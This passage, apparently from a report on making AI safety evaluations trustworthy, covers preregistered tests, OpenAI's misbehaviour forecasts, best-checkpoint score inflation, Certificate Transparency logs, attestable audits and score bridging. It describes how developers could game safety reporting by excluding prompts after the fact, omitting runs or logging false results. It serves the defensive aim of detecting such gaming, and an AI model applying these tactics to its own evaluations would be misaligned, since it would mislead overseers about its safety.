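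| Grader | File 12 | File 13 | 9 March | A only | File 12 failed some refusals for repeating the request |
| Exclusions | None | 200 prompts | 16 March | A and B | Staff reread the prompts and judged them harmless |

Because the company promised results under both versions, and separates the two changes, readers can see what each one did:

| | A's failures | B's failures | B's advantage, in points | Conclusion |
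|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 200 of 4,000 (5.0%) | 184 of 4,000 (4.6%) | 0.4 (±0.9) | No difference shown |
| New grader instructions only | 168 of 4,000 (4.2%) | 148 of 4,000 (3.7%) | 0.5 (±0.9) | No difference shown |
| Version 2 | 160 of 3,800 (4.2%) | 108 of 3,800 (2.8%) | 1.4 (±0.8) | B more resistant |

The new instructions give little cause for concern, because the company adopted them before seeing B's results and they lowered both models' failure rates by almost the same amount.

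The outcome depends on which prompts are excluded. B failed on 40 of the 200 dropped prompts and A on only 8, and the company dropped them after seeing both models' results. The company may still be right that these prompts are harmless. But if staff reread only the prompts on which B had failed, they would have missed harmless prompts that counted against A. The company could settle the question by having people review all 4,000 prompts without knowing how either model had responded. Someone who saw only the last row would learn that B fails about a third less often than A and would have no reason to ask about the exclusions.

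### What developers' reports contain

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers part of such a record for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. At a minimum, a developer must state what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party. Read literally, this requirement could allow a developer to earn full credit by stating that it had not registered the interpretation.

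In the standard's example answer, an imaginary developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that it will raise a model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that testers get past the safeguards in at least 40% of attempts, and another is that the model improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The developer may change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change.

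*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) assessed the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions, so none met even the minimum for registration. All three also missed six other criteria. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's.

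All three reports were among the most detailed of their time, and they came out before the STREAM standard, so the companies couldn't have been following it. All three assessors had helped write STREAM, but they invited each company's safety team to dispute the findings before publication.

Registration would require developers to specify in advance many details that they don't yet publish even afterwards. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results, mostly from outside safety testing, into a common format. Of the combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. The paper's framework includes preregistration of a test's design, but the cards have no fields for it. Reuel and colleagues fill the cards from public material, to spare developers extra paperwork, and leave commitments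 made before a run to separate registries.

Kaur proposes going further for tests in which people or programs attack a model. Developers would register the kinds of harm, the rates they aim to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release the model. No outside pressure yet makes them do so. Medical journals made researchers register their studies, but according to Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, the conferences and journals that publish AI research don't require preregistration.

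### A registered study and its deviations

Gringras's study is one of the fullest examples of a registered safety study. It tested whether safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold. A scaffold is software that organises the model's work, for instance by letting it use tools or by having a second copy criticise its answer. Six models each faced 2,617 test cases, both directly and through each of three scaffolds, producing 62,808 responses.

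Gringras had registered a margin of two points, within which a scaffold's effect would count as negligible. Two scaffolds each lowered the combined safety score by 0.8 points, and the intervals used for this test extended to losses of 1.2 and 1.4 points, so both effects counted as negligible. With a margin of one point, neither would have, so a researcher free to choose the margin after seeing the results could have reached either conclusion. The third scaffold, which splits each question into parts, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

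The final analysis used 60,112 responses. Of the 2,696 that Gringras left out, 2,000 came from the wrong Gemini model, 625 were empty, 66 had another item's prompt, and 5 couldn't be graded. Listing these separately lets readers see that most of the losses affected one model on one test.

The paper's table of deviations has nine entries. In four, Gringras eventually did what the plan required. One of these was the use of a language model as the grader. Keyword scoring would have distorted most of the exploratory findings. The other five are lasting changes:

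- Gringras added a sixth model before seeing which results belonged to which condition.
- The main analysis used a different statistical model from the registered one.
- It covered only the shorter version of each prompt.
- Gringras tried 18 alternative analyses in the main check and 384 in an exploratory one, compared with the 1,000 to 2,000 planned.
- A configuration error limited scaffolded answers to half the registered length.

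The last of these could have cut answers short and made scaffolds look less safe, and without the plan, readers would have had little reason to suspect this.

The registered plan's questions for measuring sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user, turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras registered replacements in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison task with no safety content. Under a rule against all amendments, the flawed questions would have remained the measure of sycophancy.

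Registration didn't ensure that Gringras followed every plan. In a second registration, for a follow-up experiment, Gringras promised to use new questions, but all 600 questions used were already in the main study. Gringras also didn't run the registered statistical tests. Gringras discloses both departures and treats the results as descriptive only, and also reports that only one of four registered predictions about particular benchmarks held up.

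### OpenAI's registered forecast for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used their simulation of ordinary traffic to predict how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They fixed a measurement window of 7 to 21 days after release and filed the plan with the Open Science Framework, a public research registry.

They give the filing date as 6 March 2026 and say this was before the release, but OpenAI dates the launch to 5 March. Time zones may explain the mismatch, which matters little because the window opened a week later.

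Their main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a forecast of no change from the previous model. The second was that it would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's hard prompts, which exist for nine of the categories. For a forecast rate *p*, with *K* cases of misbehaviour found in *N* responses, the registered penalty was:

penalty = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is smallest when *p* equals the observed rate, *K*/*N*. The researchers would average it over the categories and compare the averages. They improved the simulation after release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, then found errors in their inputs after seeing the outcomes. They published the results at all three stages:

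| Forecast | Better than "no change"? | Better than hard prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed 6 March | No (*p*-value 0.64) | Not shown (0.13) |
| Filed 20 April, outcomes unseen | Not shown (0.20) | Yes (0.006) |
| After correcting errors, outcomes seen | No (0.66) | Weak support (0.047) |

One error was a miscopied rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.2, entered as 74 per 100,000 responses instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look worse than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for the researchers' method, and the researchers warn that the final result against hard prompts no longer counts as a confirmed prediction.

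The result depended on the decision rule. The simulation had the smaller penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, so a rule that counted wins would have put it narrowly ahead. The registered rule compared average penalties, which depend most on common kinds of misbehaviour, and the simulation lost. The paper's abstract reports that the simulation beat the hard prompts and doesn't mention that the main hypothesis failed, but the registration shows which comparison the researchers had planned as the main one.

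The measurement window had closed more than three weeks before the new forecasts were made. Williams and colleagues say that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, but outsiders can't verify this from the record.

### The forecast that OpenAI never scored

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, including the 0.056% estimate for harassment. In July, it said it had changed its simulation pipeline too much to fairly check those forecasts against GPT-5.5's actual record.

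A developer can rebuild the simulation behind its forecasts as often as it likes and still test the old forecasts, provided it keeps the procedure for measuring what happens. An old prediction is just a number, so rebuilding the simulation doesn't change it. Williams and colleagues changed their simulation between March and April and still scored both sets of forecasts, because they kept the same categories, window and scoring rule.

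OpenAI could have kept the GPT-5.5 forecast testable by fixing the measurement procedure in advance and setting a date to run it. It could have registered the grader's version and instructions, the rule for sampling conversations, and the same window of 7 to 21 days after release. GPT-5.5 was released on 23 April, so that window would have closed on 14 May, eight weeks before the July card. If OpenAI had found a fault in the grader by then, it could have labelled the same sample with both the original and the corrected grader.

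OpenAI doesn't say which parts of the pipeline changed. It may have thought it unfair to judge its new method by forecasts from a cruder one. But the April card included those forecasts, and its readers would have learned from a large error how far to trust such numbers.

In July, OpenAI promised to prioritize checking its forecasts in future cards. It also tested the new pipeline by simulating GPT-5.5 on that model's own conversations, and the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. This is useful evidence about the simulation, but it doesn't test a prediction made in advance. In the disallowed content section of its September Astra card, OpenAI neither scored its July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol nor made one for Astra in ChatGPT. For that card, it used simulation to forecast misbehaviour in its internal coding work.

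### Testing many candidates and reporting one

A developer can follow a registered plan exactly and still exaggerate a model's safety by running the test on many checkpoints and publishing the best score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally safe and each score has a standard error of one point, which is what a test of 900 prompts gives at a pass rate of 90%. Chance alone will spread the scores out, and the highest will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average:

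| Equally good candidates | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

These figures assume independent errors. If every checkpoint answers the same prompts, an unusually easy set raises all their scores together and doesn't favor any one of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the inflation for ten checkpoints falls from 1.5 points to 1.1.

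Comparing the new model with an older one makes the problem worse. If the developer runs the old model once and reports the best of ten runs for the new one, the new model will look 1.5 points safer even if nothing has improved. When the developer later reruns the new model as a baseline for its successor, its score will tend to drop, making the successor look safer by comparison.

Choosing the checkpoint with the best safety score is still a good idea when the checkpoints differ in safety. If their true scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, and the measurement error also has a standard deviation of one point, the best-scoring of ten checkpoints will measure about 2.2 points above average, but its true score will be about 1.1 points above average. The developer should release that checkpoint but publish its score on new prompts that weren't used to choose it, which removes the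 inflation caused by selection.

McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes tested multiple variants of a model to do well on benchmarks of general ability. The example record guards against this by fixing the checkpoint rule and requiring a list of other runs. A company could still leave runs off the list, or file several records and publish only one. A registry can prevent multiple filings by allowing one record per test and release, but it can't detect unreported runs.

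### Whether fast releases leave time to register

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers in other fields said that preregistration could make projects longer and more stressful, although they still recommended it. AI developers work to tighter schedules than most researchers. McCaslin and colleagues note that before some past releases, safety teams had only hours or days to consider their results.

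But developers run many of the same tests on every model. The company in the example could reuse nearly the whole record for its next model, changing the models and the date. The prompts, grader instructions and settings must exist before the test can run, so filing them takes little extra work. The decision rule takes more thought, and a developer that waits for the results will have to write it with a launch date approaching.

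The objection is stronger for new tests. After it finished training Astra, OpenAI built its test of whether the model would accept a refusal from Auto-review, and it repeatedly revised the message-board test to draw out bad behaviour. Designing a test this way requires trying it on models, so a developer can't settle every detail at the start. The developer can label the first results exploratory, then freeze the test and register it for the next model.

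A developer does not have to wait for a registered result before acting on a danger. If an unplanned test shows that a model helps with attacks, the developer should immediately delay the launch or add safeguards. It needs the registration when it wants to tell others that the model has become safer.

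## Append-only public logs and proofs of what was run

A developer that registers a plan for a safety test could still alter the record later, especially if it runs the registry itself. An independent registry reduces that risk, but readers then have to trust whoever runs it. Web security engineers have built public logs that outsiders can check for themselves, because website owners had no reliable way to discover false certificates for their sites.

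### The DigiNotar certificates

When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to its encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the certificate to vouch that the key belongs to the site. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, as Laurie explains in *Certificate Transparency*, and any of them can vouch for any site.

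In June 2011 an intruder broke into the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and in July began issuing certificates in other organisations' names. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, identified 531 false certificates and warned that there could be more. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it missed one for Google's websites. By the time someone posted that certificate online on 28 August, attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

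DigiNotar couldn't give investigators a complete list of the fraudulent certificates because it kept its log files on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found signs of tampering, so the absence of suspicious entries couldn't rule out unauthorized activity. Google couldn't look up which certificates carried its name either, because certificate authorities didn't have to publish them.

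Laurie and other engineers at Google responded with Certificate Transparency. Authorities enter their certificates in public logs, browsers refuse certificates that aren't logged, and site owners watch the logs for certificates they never requested. An authority can still issue a false certificate, but the site's owner can now find it. The same mechanism could log any kind of data, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a later specification.

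### A tree of eight entries

The logs rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes in the case of the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a slight change to the file gives a completely different one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, for example, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. There is no publicly known practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work out a file from its hash except by guessing.

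Suppose the company that registered a jailbreak test in the previous section keeps a log of its work:

| Entry | Date | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March | Plan for the jailbreak test |
| 2 | 2 March | Hash of the 4,000 prompts |
| 3 | 2 March | Grader's instructions, file 12 |
| 4 | 6 March | Model A's result: 200 failures |
| 5 | 9 March | New grader's instructions, file 13 |
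| 6 | 13 March | Model B's result: 184 failures under file 12, 148 under file 13 |
| 7 | 16 March | Exclusion of 200 prompts |
| 8 | 20 March | Retirement of an older jailbreak test |

The company could publish one hash of the whole log after each new entry, but readers would have to download everything to check it. A Merkle tree makes checking much cheaper. The company hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. In this table, "1–4" means the hash that covers entries 1 to 4:

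| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | 1–8 |
| Halves | 1–4, 5–8 |
| Pairs | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 |
| Single entries | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

Changing entry 3 would change hash 3, then hash 3–4, then hash 1–4 and finally the root. The root therefore fixes the content and order of all eight entries. The standard puts one prefix before single entries and another before pairs, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. Whenever the log grows, its operator signs the new root along with the time and the number of entries.

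An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. A reader who has the signed root and a copy of file 12 can ask the operator to prove that the file is entry 3. The operator sends hashes 4, 1–2 and 5–8, and the reader then does the following:

1. Hash file 12 to get hash 3.
2. Combine hashes 3 and 4 to get hash 3–4.
3. Combine hashes 1–2 and 3–4 to get hash 1–4.
4. Combine hashes 1–4 and 5–8, and compare the result with the signed root.

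If the root computed from file 12 matches the log's root, the file is in the log, because the operator could not have found hashes that lead from a different file to the same root. The reader doesn't need to see any of the other entries.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of about a million (2^20) entries needs a proof of 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for the actions of AI agents and measured proofs of 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 hashes.

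A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose a reader saved the signed root on 13 March, when the log had six entries, and the log now has eight. To link the saved root to the present one, the operator sends the hashes of entries 1–4, 5–6 and 7–8. The reader combines 1–4 with 5–6 and checks that the result matches the saved root. The reader then combines 5–6 with 7–8 to get 5–8, combines 1–4 with 5–8, and checks that the result matches the present root.

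Both roots are computed from hashes 1–4 and 5–6, so the first six entries must be the same in both. If the company had replaced file 12 with file 13 in entry 3, to suggest that it had used the better instructions from the start, hash 1–4 would have changed and the proof would have failed. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

This check works only if someone kept the old root. Otherwise, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* warns, an operator could alter an entry and recalculate the whole tree without anyone being able to tell.

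### One log with two histories

A dishonest operator could also show different people different versions of the log. The company might show a regulator a version with the entry on the 200 excluded prompts and show the public a version without it. Each version would pass both kinds of proof because each is internally consistent. Similarly, the operator of a web certificate log could show a victim's browser a version that contains a false Google certificate and show Google a version that doesn't.

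Laurie argues that nobody has to trust a log, because anyone can check it and prove any misconduct. In the later specification, however, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could evade the checks by showing different people different versions of the log. They say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party until better defences are available.

Laurie proposed gossip as an early form of such a defence, in which browsers and websites would exchange a few recently seen roots whenever they connected. Two signed roots for the same number of entries should be identical. If they differ, the operator's signatures prove that it kept two histories or made a serious mistake.

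Independent witnesses can provide the same protection with less traffic. A witness stores the latest root it has seen from a log and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Once it has signed a root from the version of the log that contains the excluded prompts, it won't sign any later root from the version without them.

Suppose readers accept a root only if at least three of five witnesses have signed it. To get two conflicting roots accepted, the operator would need six signatures from five witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. An honest witness would refuse, so the operator would need a dishonest or faulty one.

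Monitors, not witnesses, read the entries and look for signs of trouble. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often check that a log's operator is behaving correctly but forget to check whether the entries are safe to rely on. Witnesses could confirm that entry 7 was still in the company's log, but a monitor would have to notice that the company had excluded the prompts after seeing both models' results.

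### A false certificate and a flipped bit

Public logs can expose unauthorised certificates, but this can take a long time, as a case involving Cloudflare shows. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, operates 1.1.1.1, a service that millions of devices use to look up website addresses. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

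Fina had entered the certificates in public logs, but they attracted attention only in September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed all twelve. Its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses, and because they produced too much noise, it hadn't switched them on for all its own domains. It also mishandled the first two outside reports.

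Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be in a log, so Fina could have left these certificates out. As with the version histories of medical trials, the evidence had been public for a long time before anyone acted on it.

Logs can also fail. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021) describes how a single flipped bit, probably caused by a hardware fault or a cosmic ray, made the Yeti 2022 log unusable. The error could have been corrected in an ordinary database, but in an append-only log it changes every hash above it, and the operator can't repair a root it has already signed without contradicting itself. Web users noticed nothing, partly because the system doesn't depend on any one log.

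Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which were fatal to the log. In four cases, operators signed inconsistent roots, which is what witnesses look for. At least three of these were accidents. One operator reused a log's signing key for a test log, another connected a test log to a live log's data, and a third botched a recovery. An inconsistent root therefore proves that something went wrong, but not that anyone intended to deceive.

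Certificate authorities didn't want to wait hours for a log to update, so log operators give them a signed promise to add the certificate later. The most common fatal failure was that operators never added the certificate, which happened in six cases. Ayer recommends that operators store the new root before confirming an entry.

Despite these failures, Certificate Transparency is now part of everyday web security. Many modern browsers reject a certificate unless at least two logs have acknowledged it. According to Cloudflare Radar's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log*, logs still use either the original version's interface or a simpler one based on static files. Version 2.0 is officially experimental. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues, 2026) proposes building logging into the certificates themselves. This would reduce the load from certificates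 with shorter lifetimes and from the larger signatures needed to resist quantum computers. Other parties would also check the log and add their own signatures, much as witnesses do.

### What a developer would log

A safety log would be tiny compared with a certificate log. Even a developer that recorded every test, grader and result separately might add only a few hundred entries for each model, so it could wait for each entry to be confirmed instead of relying on a promise that it will be added later. The developer also wouldn't have to write the software from scratch. Google's *Transparent Logging* describes Trillian, a project that extends the design of Certificate Transparency to other kinds of data.

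Some information has to be readable for the log to help outsiders, while other parts can stay secret behind a hash:

| Entry | Readable by everyone | Can stay behind a hash |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Models, conditions, denominator, decision rule | Details that would help attackers |
| Test set | Name, version, number of prompts | The prompts |
| Grader | Name, version, date of change | The instructions |
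| Result | Score, number of failures, the model's hash | The model's responses |
| Retirement | Reason, last scores, replacement | – |
| System card | Date, version, list of changes | – |

The last row would have helped with OpenAI's unexplained revision of the GPT-5.4 card. If OpenAI had logged a hash of each version, everyone could see from the log that the card had changed, and anyone with a copy of either version could prove that it was genuine.

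A hash can commit a developer to a secret test without revealing it. For example, the developer could publish the hash of its test prompts and later give the prompt file to an auditor, who hashes the file and compares the result with the published hash. If the developer has changed even one comma, the hashes will differ.

A plain hash does not hide a secret that others could guess. Suppose the company wants to commit to a pass mark without revealing it to the team that trains the model. A mark between 0.0% and 100.0%, given to one decimal place, has only 1,001 possible values, and anyone could hash them all in a fraction of a second. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) makes the same point about audit records for AI systems. To prevent this, the company can join a long random number, called a salt, to the secret before hashing. Outsiders would then have to guess the salt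 as well, which is impossible in practice. The company keeps the salt private until it reveals the secret, then discloses both.

The company can also reveal only part of a test. It could salt and hash each of the 4,000 prompts separately, arrange the hashes in a separate Merkle tree and log only the root. After the test, an auditor picks 50 responses at random, and the company must show the prompt behind each one with an inclusion proof of 12 hashes. The other 3,950 prompts stay secret. If the company had replaced 200 of the prompts after 2 March, the auditor would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one replacement.

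Secret commitments let a company cheat in a way that open ones don't. It could log hashes of five versions of a test, run them all, and reveal only the version that made its model look best. Outsiders would see five hashes but couldn't tell that they belonged to the same test. The company should give each commitment a readable name and version number, and reveal all of them, including those it didn't use, to an auditor by a fixed date.

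Someone outside the company also needs to confirm the date, because the company could set its own clock back. If a witness records when it first saw a root, the entries under that root must have been written by then. The witness can't rule out that the company had already tried the test in private.

### Proving that a test ran on a model

A log entry with a score doesn't prove that anyone ran the test. The developer could have made up the number or tested a different model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prove what was run when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep the model's weights private, and the auditor wants to keep the prompts from the developer, who could train the model on them.

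Their design uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that encrypts its own memory and keeps out even the computer's owner. The hardware can also sign a statement of exactly which software is running inside, called an attestation. The audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and data.
2. The sealed environment starts, creates an encryption key and produces an attestation, which both sides check.
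3. The developer sends the encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test. Only the sealed environment can decrypt them.
4. The environment runs the test and produces one overall result. A new attestation ties that result to the hashes of the model, code and data, and goes into a public log.
5. When a customer uses the model, another sealed environment checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log, and attaches proof of this to each answer.

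The last step would let outsiders confirm that the model being sold is the one described in the safety documents, a confirmation that Abraham and Bucknall found missing.

Schnabl and colleagues designed the system to withstand attackers who intercept or alter network traffic, and attackers who control the computer and try to read its memory. The design does not cover attacks that only stop the system from working. Users also have to trust the hardware's maker, which is Amazon in the prototype, and researchers have found ways to break several such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several makers would let readers choose which attestation to believe, but it would give a thief more chances, because breaking any one of the systems would expose the model and the test.

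The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The sealed environment had little memory and no graphics processor, so the researchers had to compress the model. They ran the compressed model on an ordinary processor for comparison, and the uncompressed one on a graphics processor:

| | Sealed environment | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
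|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers, general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost of the sealed environment at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but this figure matches the ordinary processor. By the paper's prices, the sealed environment costs about 48 times as much as a graphics processor.

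The added time is a bigger problem than the added cost. If each of the company's 4,000 prompts used 500 tokens, including the response, the test would cost about $116 in the sealed environment and $2.40 on the graphics processor. But it would take nearly 13 days instead of under three hours, and a much larger model would take longer still. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with sealed environments to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. But when they wrote, one environment couldn't span the several graphics processors that the largest models need.

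Compression also changes which model the score describes. The system can prove that a developer made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two are equally safe. Their general-knowledge scores differed by 7.5 points, though Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how much text each model could take in at once. If customers use the full model, an attested score for the compressed one reflects different test conditions.

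Publishing only one overall result protects the auditor's prompts, but then nobody can regrade the same responses if the grader changes. To allow regrading, the environment could give the auditor an encrypted copy of the responses and log the copy's hash.

When the grader is a language model, it needs an attestation too. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) designs one for public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications. Each score comes with a signed record of the model, rubric, prompt template and application behind it, so an auditor can confirm that the agency used its declared rubric while keeping that rubric hidden from applicants. A safety developer could use the same kind of record to show that it used the same grader for two models. Bicakci stresses that the record doesn't show that the score was fair or correct.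 A grader that wrongly fails translations of hateful text will make the same mistake in a sealed environment.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), from Intel Labs, extends the approach to the rest of a model's history. It combines sealed environments with public logs to record how developers prepare data and train, test and release a model. These records could show that a safety test used the checkpoint that the company later released. *Atlas* assumes that whoever runs the log is honest, so outsiders would still need witnesses.

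Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust hardware. A developer would produce a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular result on a particular test, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the model or the prompts. Producing these proofs takes far more computation than running the model. Bicakci considers them impractical for models with tens of billions of parameters. Many of the models that leading companies sell are larger than that.

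These audit systems are research designs and prototypes, and none of them logs a leading AI developer's own safety results. The closest commercial technology mainly protects private data. Bicakci reports that Microsoft runs language models in sealed environments under a public policy that lists the approved models, software and system prompts. Bicakci also reports that Anthropic has published a technical approach to private processing. The change logs in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents are easier to read than a Merkle tree, but the companies host the logs and could rewrite them.

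### False entries and missing runs

A log proves that a company made a statement by a certain date and hasn't altered it since. If the company had recorded 84 failures for Model B instead of 184, every inclusion and consistency proof would still succeed. The false entry would be riskier for the company than a false line in an editable document, though, because the company couldn't later deny having made it. A regulator with access to the saved responses could check the entry against them.

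Missing runs are harder to detect. A company could test ten checkpoints, log the best result and delete the other nine. Signing every record doesn't solve this because, as Beshane notes, an operator can drop records before adding them to a signed tree.

The company could be required to log the start of each run before the model sees its first prompt. A start without a result would be visible in the log, and the company would have to explain whether the run crashed or went badly. It could also log each response as it arrives. Beshane's prototype saved about 240 signed records a second to disk, so logging 4,000 responses would add less than 20 seconds. That rate comes from a single laptop-class processor and a very simple task, but it suggests logging speed isn't the main obstacle.

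Starting entries would also help with attestable audits. A developer that controls the computer and has some way to tell that a test is going badly could cut the power before the environment publishes a result. Schnabl and colleagues don't defend against this, since they exclude attacks that only stop the system. A starting entry in the log would at least make the interruption visible.

These logs and proofs don't reveal runs on a separate computer that the company never mentions. If the company has the prompts, it can run the test there as often as it likes and log only the final run. An auditor can prevent this by keeping the prompts secret and releasing them only to a sealed environment that logs each run when it starts. The company could still practise on similar prompts, but every attempt at the real test would appear in the log.

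## Linking old scores to new ones, and metrics that can move only one way

A log can show when a developer replaced a test, but it can't make scores from the two tests comparable. Official statisticians have the same problem when they revise a classification, as do exam designers when they write new questions, and both have developed ways to keep results comparable across such changes.

### Counting the same deaths twice

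Most countries classify causes of death with the International Classification of Diseases. When the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth in 1999, the new rules assigned some deaths to different causes, so part of any change from 1998 came from the rules. To measure that part, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took 1,852,671 deaths from 1996 and classified each one under both revisions. For each cause they calculated a ratio:

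comparability ratio = deaths under the new rules / deaths under the old rules

When the same death certificates were counted under new rules, the number of deaths attributed to septicemia, a severe infection of the blood, rose from 17,791 to 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6974, according to *Comparability Ratio*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so about 30% of those deaths would have seemed to disappear in 1999. The new rules more often treat pneumonia as the result of another illness, such as a stroke, and count the death under that illness.

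Analysts can multiply an old count by the ratio to estimate what it would have been under the new rules. Anderson and colleagues advise caution because a ratio near 1 can hide movement in both directions. Their ratio for cancer was 1.0068, but a substantial number of deaths had moved into the category and others had moved out. Their sample also lacked a fifth of the year's deaths, mostly because the coding software had rejected those records and staff had not yet coded them by hand. A comparison that omits difficult cases may be wrong for them.

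A developer that changes only its grader or rubric can copy this method by grading the same saved responses twice. If it changes the prompts, it has no old responses to regrade and needs a bridge run, in which it runs the old model on the new test.

### A bridge run in points and in log-odds

Suppose a developer replaces a jailbreak test of 2,000 prompts with a harder one of the same size. Model A resisted 96% of attacks on the old test and resists 90% on the new one. The developer runs its successor, Model B, only on the new test, where it resists 95%.

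Model A scored 6.0 points lower on the new test than on the old one, with a margin of error of 1.6 points either way. The developer can't continue the old series by adding 6.0 points to model B's score, because that would give 101%. A harder test doesn't lower every model's score by the same number of points, since near 100% a small difference in points can mean a large difference in how often a model fails. Going from 98% to 99% halves a model's failures, while going from 50% to 51% reduces them by only 2%.

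Log-odds avoid this problem. The odds of passing are the passes divided by the failures, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| | Score | Odds of passing | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, old test | 96.0% | 24 to 1 | 3.178 |
| Model A, new test | 90.0% | 9 to 1 | 2.197 |
| Model B, new test | 95.0% | 19 to 1 | 2.944 |
| Model B, old test (estimate) | 98.1% | 50.7 to 1 | 3.925 |

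The new test lowered model A's log-odds by 0.981. Adding 0.981 to model B's log-odds of 2.944 gives 3.925, which converts back to 98.1%. The estimate combines the sampling errors of three runs, so its 95% interval is fairly wide, from 97.3% to 98.6%.

Comparing two models on the same prompts takes fewer prompts than this suggests, because only the prompts on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose A fails 100 of 1,000 prompts and B fails 80, including 70 that A also fails. B's two-point improvement has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, compared with 2.5 if the models had been tested on separate sets of prompts. OpenAI used a paired test of this kind, the McNemar test, for GPT-5.5 Instant's scores on disallowed content.

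The log-odds estimate assumes that the new test shifts every model by the same amount. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, checked this for six models tested on both MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. If the assumption holds, a line fitted to the models' scores on the two tests has a slope of 1. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds but 1.312 in points, so a 10-point gap between two models on MMLU became a gap of about 13 points on MMLU-Pro.

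Log-odds won't always work so neatly. Costa also compared two versions of a test by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Across seven models, the slope of new horizons against old ones was 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. Two models whose horizons differed by a factor of 4 on the old version would therefore differ by a factor of about 5.3 on the new one.

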